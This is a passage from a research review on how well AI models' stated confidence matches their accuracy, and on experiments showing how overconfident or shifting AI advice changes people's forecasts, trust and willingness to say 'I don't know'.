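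With stock prices, the error can go the other way. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 1,283 contests, each with 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks, and asked it to rank the stocks for the following week. The latest week's return had more than ten times as much influence on the ranking as the previous week's. For people in the same contests, the ratio was about three. GPT-4o ranked stocks higher after a good week, but real stocks tended to do slightly worse after one.

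Its average confidence in these rankings was 73%, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that accounting for it made the forecasts more accurate. Prompting helped only a little. A general instruction to avoid human biases had a modest effect in a related test on the whole market, while a summary of the research on trend-following reduced the influence of the latest month by about a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed trends similarly.

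Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a stock's expected return next month and a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual return. They gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns for each of 485 cases.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Past returns in the prompt | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 2.0% | 1.38% | 1.12% |
| Average width of the 80% range | 21.1 points | 24.8 points | – |
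| Share of actual returns inside the range | 69.3% | 78.0% | – |

GPT-4o's forecasts were both optimistic and overconfident. The returns it forecast were too high on average, but it also underestimated how often a stock would do extremely well. Actual returns were above the top of its 80% range in 19% of cases and below the bottom in 11%, when each should have been 10%. The tenth and ninetieth percentiles of past returns would have given a better range. Company finance chiefs did far worse in an earlier survey, in which only 36% of market returns fell inside their 80% ranges.

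The forecasts became extremely optimistic over longer periods. When Chen and colleagues asked a 2024 model for the average monthly return over the next ten years, its forecasts averaged 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year. An advisor with an ordinary appetite for risk would recommend far too many shares if it relied on this forecast.

### Six models and three exam answers

A case study from October 2026 covers more recent models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with their authors: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The models rated their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. The accuracy and confidence figures in the table are from sessions where the prompt didn't say where the answers came from. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%. The correlation between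 confidence and correctness also includes sessions that used three other versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Confidence differed reliably between models, but for five of the six it did not help distinguish right matches from wrong ones. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were, if anything, more confident when they were wrong. Even for Claude Fable 5, confidence accounted for only about 1% of the variation in correctness. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the first advisor in the opening example, whose confidence was right on average but did not indicate which forecasts to trust. Someone who chose the most confident model would have picked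 DeepSeek V4, the least accurate.

The task used three texts on one topic in one language, so the hundreds of ratings from each model concern only three different problems. A model that was slightly more confident about a text it usually misjudged would show a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy, even if its confidence tracked its accuracy well on other tasks. Lee's correlations also treat the three matches in a session as independent, although one wrong match forces another. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

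Lee also chose the texts because they were misleading. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual. Suppose that 80% of formal answers like this one come from adults. A well-calibrated model would be 80% confident that an adult wrote it, and would be wrong every time if the text was chosen as an exception. The study shows that models can be confidently wrong when the usual cues fail, but it cannot show how often that happens in general, and Lee does not claim otherwise.

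### Missing clinical information

Released models also differed widely in the earlier medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, in which "insufficient information" was the only right choice.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 87% | 42% | 0.49 |
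| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 97% | 83% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 100% | 76% | 0.76 |

GPT-5 recognised the missing answer half as often as GPT-4o did but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because it guessed with less confidence. Its ECE was higher and does not reflect this advantage. A doctor who checks any answer given with less than 80% confidence would be safer with GPT-5, while one who acts on every answer would be safer with GPT-4o. The counts of confident errors depend on the 80% cutoff, and Llama's are unreliable because the paper reports slightly more confident errors than total errors for it.

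Llama's confidence also depended on how it was measured. The average token probability of its chosen answer was only 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split among four options would give. If that measurement is right, the token probabilities showed clear uncertainty that the stated number did not reflect.

### Differences between successive versions

Drift is a change between versions of a deployed model, so the most relevant comparisons are between successive releases from one developer. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models without web search on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The Brier scores below are for questions that closed after June 2025. A forecaster that used the overall share of "yes" outcomes as its probability for every question would have scored 0.216.

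| Older version | Brier score | Newer version | Brier score | Change on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | +0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | +0.009 |

Neither newer version was better, even though their training data extend past June 2025 and could include some of the outcomes. The decline for Opus is statistically significant but fragile, because about a third of it comes from 34 questions about geopolitics, on which the score worsened from 0.102 to 0.229.

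A worse Brier score could come from worse calibration or worse discrimination. By the earlier formula, raising every forecast by 9.5 percentage points would worsen a well-calibrated model's score by 0.009. Becoming slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, with no change in confidence, could worsen it by the same amount, so the overall score cannot be used to tell a decoupled shift from a loss of skill. The lack of improvement is also compatible with ForecastBench's progress of 0.016 a year. At that rate, two versions released a few months apart would differ by only about 0.005, and ForecastBench's leading systems can look up current information.

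Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt in spring 2026 and ranked them by how well they forecast compared with one another. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and the much older o3 with 8.5. All three had access to a news service. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, so newer versions were not reliably better forecasters.

OpenAI's models show a clearer change in confidence. On the ordinary medical questions, GPT-4o was right 78.4% of the time with an average confidence of 90.9%, while GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time with an average confidence of 80.9%. In Lee's study, confidence fell by 22 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 38 points. Both are decoupled shifts, because a rise in accuracy cannot explain a fall in confidence. Both also brought confidence much closer to accuracy.

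The models' willingness to commit to an answer changed less uniformly. GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" less often than GPT-4o. On the task of matching exam answers, however, GPT-4o never refused, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 15 sessions. In 12 of those 15, the prompt included the detail that the answers came from a community-college exam. The first task gave the model an option for not answering, while the second required it to object to the question, so hedging on one task may not predict the trend on another.

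Lee suggests that OpenAI may have deliberately trained its newer models to be better calibrated and to decline more often. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. Two years of development separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could have changed the training data, the size of the model, the rewards and the way it reasons before answering, any of which might have lowered its confidence. Comparing released versions can show that confidence changed without a matching change in accuracy, but finding the cause requires a training experiment that changes one thing at a time.

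## Experiments on people who receive confident advice

Real users might ignore or discount an advisor's stated percentage, but the earlier calculation of how much a shift in confidence harms them assumed that they believe it. The most useful experiments change an advisor's confidence while keeping its answers the same. If the answers get worse too, nobody can tell how much of the harm came from the change in confidence.

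### The same answers with different confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was a script that got 70% of the photographs right in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants practised on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

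A second experiment, also with 126 people, added help during practice. Participants read a notice explaining whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned after each photograph whether they had been right, and saw the AI's overall score at the end. In the table, over-reliance is the researchers' measure of how often people followed wrong advice, and the gain is the improvement from people's first answers to their final ones.

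| AI's average confidence | Help in practice | Advice adopted | Over-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 8.0 points |

Without help, ten points of overconfidence in the AI's advice raised adoption by 13 points and lowered people's accuracy by 4.7 points. Underconfidence lowered accuracy slightly more, because people rejected correct advice. If users' thresholds for acting were spread evenly, as in the earlier model, a ten-point rise in confidence would change about one decision in ten. The observed change is close to that, so participants seem to have taken the percentages more or less at face value.

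Even so, the overconfident advice was better than none. People working alone got about 65% of these photographs right, so final accuracy was roughly 77% with the calibrated AI and 72% with the overconfident one. Overconfidence removed about two-fifths of the benefit of having an advisor.

Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and most people in both groups with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. With the extra help, 74% recognised the overconfidence, and over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%. But they also came to distrust the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Their accuracy did not improve reliably more than it did without the help.

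Ideally, people would have subtracted ten points from each percentage and changed nothing else. The notice may have led them to overcorrect, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. People also had only ten practice photographs to learn a correction from, so they might do better over many repeated trials.

Showing a model's confidence can also be worse than showing its answer alone. In Sun, Li and colleagues' *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right. They could then revise both after seeing an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, with or without the model's stated confidence. Before seeing any advice, people were overconfident by about 4 percentage points, while every model tested was overconfident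 by at least 20.

Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also raised their overconfidence, by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Adding the model's confidence did not significantly increase accuracy further. People who had been less sure of their own answers had the largest increases in both accuracy and overconfidence, while surer people hardly changed. Model answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% did not make people more accurate, but still made them more confident.

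Under the earlier cost formula, the gain in accuracy outweighs the added overconfidence. Raising accuracy from 66% to 72% increases the average payoff by about 0.04, while raising overconfidence from 4 to 12 points reduces it by about 0.006. This result depends on how people use the probability. Sun and colleagues show that the added overconfidence can outweigh the gain in accuracy when people invest much more as their perceived chance of success rises.

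### Confidence that outlasts the advice

An advisor's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In Li, Yang and colleagues' *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 participants used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, rating their confidence in their own answer each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

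People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and afterwards remained closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Their accuracy did not change. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. The correlation between participants' accuracy and their confidence was only 0.17 at the start, and it fell to 0.06 and then 0.03. Telling people after each case whether they were right weakened the effect.

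This borrowed confidence does not necessarily make people follow the AI more. When the AI acted as an advisor, people with poorer calibration rejected more of its right predictions and followed fewer of its wrong ones. Li and colleagues suggest that these people relied more on their own answers because they had become surer of themselves. A confident advisor could therefore lead people to accept wrong advice because it is more persuasive, or to reject right advice because they have become more confident in their own answers.

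The evidence for borrowing is weaker than that from the photographs, because every participant saw the same well-calibrated AI. Nobody judged all 120 cases without an AI, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from practice. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's level came down towards it, which practice would not explain. But unusually high ratings tend to fall when researchers measure them again, with or without an AI. Giving different groups AIs with different levels of confidence would show whether people borrow the AI's confidence.

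### Longer explanations and surer wording

Chatbots seldom attach a percentage to an answer, so users usually have to judge from the text how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 301 people, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o to questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. Participants read each answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was right.

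When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. People also trusted the models too much on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked an even mix of questions the models were sure and unsure about, and the two models answered only 50% and 55% of them correctly. A person who assumed a higher success rate from everyday use would therefore look overconfident.

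In another experiment, researchers isolated the effect of style by having the models explain the same answers in wording that was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and at three lengths. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies had about nine words and gave no reasons. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so neither wording nor length indicated whether the answer was right.

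People still trusted the replies more, giving higher estimates, when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare replies, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between the two. The hundred extra words therefore raised trust without helping people spot errors. This matters for detecting drift because an update that makes a model wordier could raise users' confidence even if its percentages and hedges stay the same.

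An assistant's stated confidence becomes useful when it follows the model's token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues showed this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when an answer with a low probability was worded as "not sure". In this subset, people's trust was better calibrated, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, and nobody used an assistant that worked this way.

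The improvement in trust did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people much if they have no better answer, although outside the experiment it could prompt them to ask an expert.

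### A forecasting assistant designed to be overconfident

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with a simple claim of harm. In November 2023, they asked people for numerical forecasts on six questions that would resolve at the end of December. They analyzed data from 991 people, each of whom chatted with one of three assistants.

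Two of the assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo. One had a prompt describing the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from how often similar events have happened (the base rate) and giving a range for each estimate. The other had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to give forecasts.

The researchers also asked the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants to make forecasts on their own. The table shows how far those forecasts were from the truth, followed by the average error of the people who used each assistant. People's errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors on the same question, after trimming extreme values.

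| Question | Careful assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone | Control users | Careful assistant's users | Overconfident assistant's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing speed | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
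| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | – | – | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The careful assistant was closer to the truth on all six questions, yet people who used it did no better overall than those who used the overconfident one. Compared with the control group, people made errors that were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

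The question about Bitcoin distorts this comparison. Participants had to forecast the network's hash rate, the number of guesses its computers make per second, and the right answer was enormous. Many people seem to have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead. That mistake was less than half as common among users of the overconfident assistant, whose median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher than the others'. Without this question, the improvements over the control were 41% for the careful assistant and 29% for the overconfident one, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so this result needs replication.

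Either way, people with an assistant designed to mislead them forecast better than the control group. One likely reason is that most people have little idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, or how many AI papers appear in a month. Even an estimate that is 46% too high helps someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. The question about roubles fits this explanation. The current exchange rate was a good guide and easy to look up, and the overconfident assistant's users did slightly worse than the control group, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. The experiment does not test either explanation.

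This result offers only limited reassurance about overconfidence. The prompt changed the assistant's accuracy as well as its confidence, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of confidence. The researchers also scored people's estimates without asking how sure they were of them. The overconfident assistant might have left its users with better estimates but far too much confidence in them, and a user deciding how much money to stake on an estimate would then stake too much.

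The control group is also hard to compare with the others, because its assistant differed both in the strength of its model and in whether it would give numbers. No group worked without an assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their data therefore cannot rule out that people did worse with an assistant than they would have alone, though they think this is unlikely. No group used an ordinary GPT-4 Turbo either, the model most users would otherwise have had.

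The results differ again when people's forecasts are combined by taking the median. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecast's error averaged 0.11 with the careful assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the overconfident assistant, probably because all six of the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were too high. Taking the median already removes the effect of wild individual guesses, so helping people avoid them does little to improve the group's forecast. The median does not remove a bias that everyone takes from the same assistant. With the Bitcoin question included, the order reverses and the overconfident assistant's group has the lowest error (0.41, compared with 0.52 and 0.55). An assistant could therefore improve individual employees' forecasts and still worsen the forecast that their firm gets by pooling them.

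### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then asked ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed the share with peers, and both groups made new forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. The forecasts of those who talked to peers became more conservative and more accurate.

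Everyone forecast the same price on the same date, so the experiment has only one outcome despite its many participants. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the optimistic forecasts would probably have been more accurate. The choice of share also matters. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to predict that shares that have risen recently will keep rising. That tendency would lead to optimistic forecasts for a share like Nvidia, but might lead to pessimistic ones for a share that had fallen.

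The experiment also had no group that revised its forecasts without advice. The comparison between ChatGPT and peers is fair because chance has little effect in groups this large, but it can't show whether ChatGPT made forecasts worse or talking to peers made them better. The comparison with people's earlier forecasts suggests that ChatGPT did harm, but some people might have raised their estimates on a second look anyway. Parra-Moyano and colleagues mention several possible causes, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends, its air of authority and the restraining effect of group discussion. Testing these would require many shares, including some in decline, and versions of the same advice with different levels of confidence.

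### Advice that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined a more basic decision, whether to answer at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

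In the first two experiments, access to the AI cut the share of questions people declined to answer from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%. Study 2 added a confidence rating and, for half the participants, payment for accuracy. Those participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition in Study 2 | Average confidence (0–100) | Right answers | Declined |
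|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| AI, no payment | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| No AI, payment | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
| AI, payment | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

Without the AI or payment, people's confidence was close to their accuracy. With the AI, confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy fell by 18.

When money was at stake, people with access to the AI recovered some accuracy, but their misplaced confidence hardly changed. They consulted the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. They still almost never declined to answer, although under these payments answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. If the percentages in the table cover all six questions, people with the AI would have lost about 38 cents on average and people without it about 8 cents.

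In Study 3, the researchers restated the payments before every question, which had a slightly larger effect. People with the AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, while people with the same payments and no AI declined 41%. Right answers rose from 11% to 16% with the AI, compared with 27% without it. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now do. Payment raised right answers from 7% to 14% and declined questions from 1% to 7%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but it did not in any of the three studies.

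Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice could not be sensible delegation because the advice was bad. But the participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions on which the AI fails. Someone whose assistant is usually right has good reason to follow it, and will do badly on a test made up of its mistakes. Lee's exam answers raised the same problem for models. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got these film questions right, apart from the hardest one, so people with those assistants might well have gained from following them. The experiments show that people seldom say "I don't know" when an answer is available, so a wrong answer does more harm. But they did not vary how sure the AI sounded, so they do not show how much a more hesitant AI would help.

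### Surveys of people who lost money

None of these experiments put people's savings at risk, but surveys cover the use of AI with real money. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), 40% of 4,000 people surveyed by the data company J.D. Power had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. More than a third of those users said it helped them make smarter decisions, about the same share as for advice from banks.

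The most widely repeated figure on losses is that 19% lost more than $100 by following an AI's financial advice. It comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may have a commercial interest in doubts about free chatbots. It is unclear which group the 19% refers to, because the headline of Kessel (2025), *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, applies it to people who took such advice, while the text applies it to all Americans.

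Only 20% of respondents had acted on an AI's financial advice, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll: 20% lost money on bad AI financial advice* (2025), so it matters a lot whether the 19% who lost money are a share of everyone surveyed or only of those who acted on the advice. If they are a share of everyone, 95% of those who acted lost money, which is hard to believe. If they are a share of those who acted, about 4% of all respondents lost money. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as bad advice and were not asked how they lost the money.

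A survey that the Harris Poll ran for the personal finance company NerdWallet in June 2026 has a clearer method. El Issa and Renter (2026), in *Data: Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice*, report that 496 of 2,003 adults had asked a chatbot about personal finance, and 27% of those had acted on its advice. Of those who acted, 39% said the most recent advice had improved their finances, 29% said it had hurt them, and 32% saw no effect. These percentages come from only about 134 people, too few to be sure that the advice helped more people than it hurt.

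Fortune (2025) describes an Intuit Credit Karma survey in which 80% of the younger adults who had used AI for financial advice said it had helped, though more than half had made a bad decision. Surveys like these make it plausible that some people lose money on chatbot advice, but they are weak evidence about confidence because they did not record how sure the chatbot sounded. They also do not show what the same people would have lost by following a friend, a bank or their own instincts.

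### When confident advice harms and when it helps

Differences in how accurate the advisor is compared with the person explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies. Someone who follows an advisor on every question will be exactly as accurate as the advisor. For the photographs, that would mean 70%, compared with 65% for people working alone. People with the calibrated AI reached about 77% because they could follow it on some photographs and trust themselves on others. When the AI was overconfident, they reached 72%, only slightly better than if they had always followed it.

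An overconfident advisor is therefore most harmful to people who know things that it does not. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants answered 28% of the film questions correctly on their own, but only 10% with an AI that was nearly always wrong. An overconfident advisor can still help people who know less than it does, such as many of those who estimated the number of flights. The participants in the MMLU experiment knew so little themselves that better-matched wording could not improve their choices.

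It also matters whether people can check the advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on two kinds of problem. In an experiment with 27 people on visual puzzles, seeing an AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

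On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, explanations helped a great deal. The AI was right on 60% of the questions in every group. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5%, well above the AI's own score. They also corrected more of its errors (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). One plausible reason is that readers can follow a verbal argument and find the faulty step, which is much harder when words describe a visual pattern. But each group had only 20 people, and the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the visual puzzles and from GPT-5 for the logic questions. GPT-5 may simply have written better explanations.

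These comparisons all concern people choosing an answer. When people must also decide how much to risk, overconfidence can hurt them even if the advisor knows more than they do. Suppose a client can bet at even odds on events that the client would call correctly half the time and the advisor 60% of the time. The client does well to follow the advisor's picks. The Kelly rule, a standard rule for long-run growth, is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's savings on each such bet, where p is the chance of winning. At the true 60%, the client should stake 20%. If the advisor claims 90%, the rule gives 80%, and a client who stakes that much on every bet will almost certainly be ruined in the long run, despite winning 60% of the time.

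## Experiments on learning an advisor's confidence and on model updates

Regular users of an advisor see many more answers than people did in the photograph experiment, and might learn to correct for its overconfidence on their own. If they did, a stable bias would do limited harm, and an update that changed the bias after users had adjusted to it would be more dangerous.

### Fifty rounds with immediate feedback

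Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this kind of learning with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. Each of 50 rounds began with a one-second animation of coloured dots. Participants then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, with its confidence to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

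The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. Li and Steyvers generated the confidence on the log-odds scale, ln(c/(1 − c)), where 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. They used one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers. Each curve had a standard deviation of 0.5, and their means were 2 units apart. The table gives the middle of each curve as a percentage, followed by how often people judged the AI correctly.

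| AI's confidence | When right | When wrong | Success, rounds 1–10 | Success, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had learned to tell right answers from wrong. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, the people who received a warning came to distrust both.

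Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the group that saw it, 44% of people failed to get above 60% success in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Most people seem to expect higher confidence to mean a better answer, and many could not unlearn that expectation.

The task was unusually easy in that the two bell curves barely overlap. This gives the AI an AUROC of about 0.998, while many of the language models in earlier experiments scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Even the overconfident AI gave more than 73% confidence to only about 2% of its wrong answers. Believing it only above that level therefore worked almost perfectly, but no such simple rule exists for a model that is often wrong when it is 95% confident.

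### Baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of two quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person believes the AI regardless of its stated confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how much a change in stated confidence changes that belief. If the AI states confidence c, the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right follows from

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

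After each round, the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both quantities then move in proportion to the surprise, g − v:

- b changes by α × (g − v)
- w changes by β × (g − v) × ln(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α and β set the size of each step, and the model allows different rates after right and wrong answers.

Suppose someone starts with b and w both at 0.6, close to the averages Li and Steyvers estimated, and the AI is 60% confident. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, so the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.84, which gives v = 70%. The AI is wrong, so the surprise is −0.70. With the rates estimated for errors in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.28 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI states 60%, the person estimates a 63% chance that it is right.

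Over 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. These averages imply that people at first believed the AI when its confidence exceeded 20% to 28%, but by the end only when it exceeded about 66%. The ideal cut-off was 73%. With the underconfident AI, baseline trust rose to 2.5.

The model matched 75% of individual decisions. In the reversed group, the people who learned ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they took high confidence as a reason to doubt the advice. The others ended near zero, so they mostly ignored the advisor's confidence. Li and Steyvers attribute the difference to how fast people updated their sensitivity. But they had already sorted people by success, so this explanation partly restates the result.

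### Why learning from real forecasts is harder

Participants received 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. A manager who gets one forecast a week would need almost a year to collect as many. If each forecast takes three months to resolve, the manager will receive about 13 more before learning how the first one turned out. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that late or missing feedback would make learning harder.

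Some outcomes never become known. If an advisor warns against an acquisition and the firm drops the plan, nobody finds out whether the deal would have failed. A user who has stopped following the advice may therefore never see the evidence that would restore their trust.

An overconfident advisor can also look well calibrated in a small sample. If it says 80% on ten forecasts, and such forecasts come true 60% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that at least eight of the ten will come true. But real users can often check an answer against their own knowledge, which participants could not do with the dots.

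### A calculation: an old cut-off after an update

Li and Steyvers did not change any participant's AI during the experiment, but their set-up can also be used to calculate what would happen if the AI changed after someone had learned to interpret its confidence.

Take a person who has learned the best cut-off for the standard AI, which is log-odds of 0, or 50% confidence. The average right answer is at 1 and the average wrong answer at −1, so each is two standard deviations from the cut-off. The person accepts about 98% of right answers and rejects about 98% of wrong ones. (Li and Steyvers put the best possible success at 97%, because participants saw rounded percentages.)

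An update then makes the AI overconfident. Its mean confidence rises from 1 to 2 for right answers and from −1 to 0 for wrong ones, while the spread stays at 0.5 and the AI is still right half the time. The person keeps the old cut-off of 0 and now accepts practically every right answer, but also accepts half of the wrong ones because they are centred on the cut-off. The share of answers the person judges correctly falls from about 98% to (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%.

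This is a decoupled shift, and the AI's discrimination has not changed either. Moving the cut-off to log-odds of 1, or 73% confidence, would bring success back to 98%. A third of the answers the person accepts are now wrong, up from about 2%, so they might soon notice the problem if they got immediate feedback. If they saw outcomes only once a quarter, they would go on accepting wrong answers for months.

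The size of the drop depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the spread were 2 instead of 0.5, the AUROC would be a more realistic 0.76, and the same shift would lower success only from 69% to 67%. The share of wrong answers accepted would still rise from 31% to 50%, while the share of right answers accepted would rise from 69% to 84%. A user who loses much more from wrong advice than they gain from right advice would therefore be harmed more than the two-point drop suggests.

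### Trust after confident errors

Users may also react strongly to a few glaring mistakes. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Across all versions, 297 people each saw a series of 60 questions with an AI's answers and confidence. For each question, they judged whether the AI's answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

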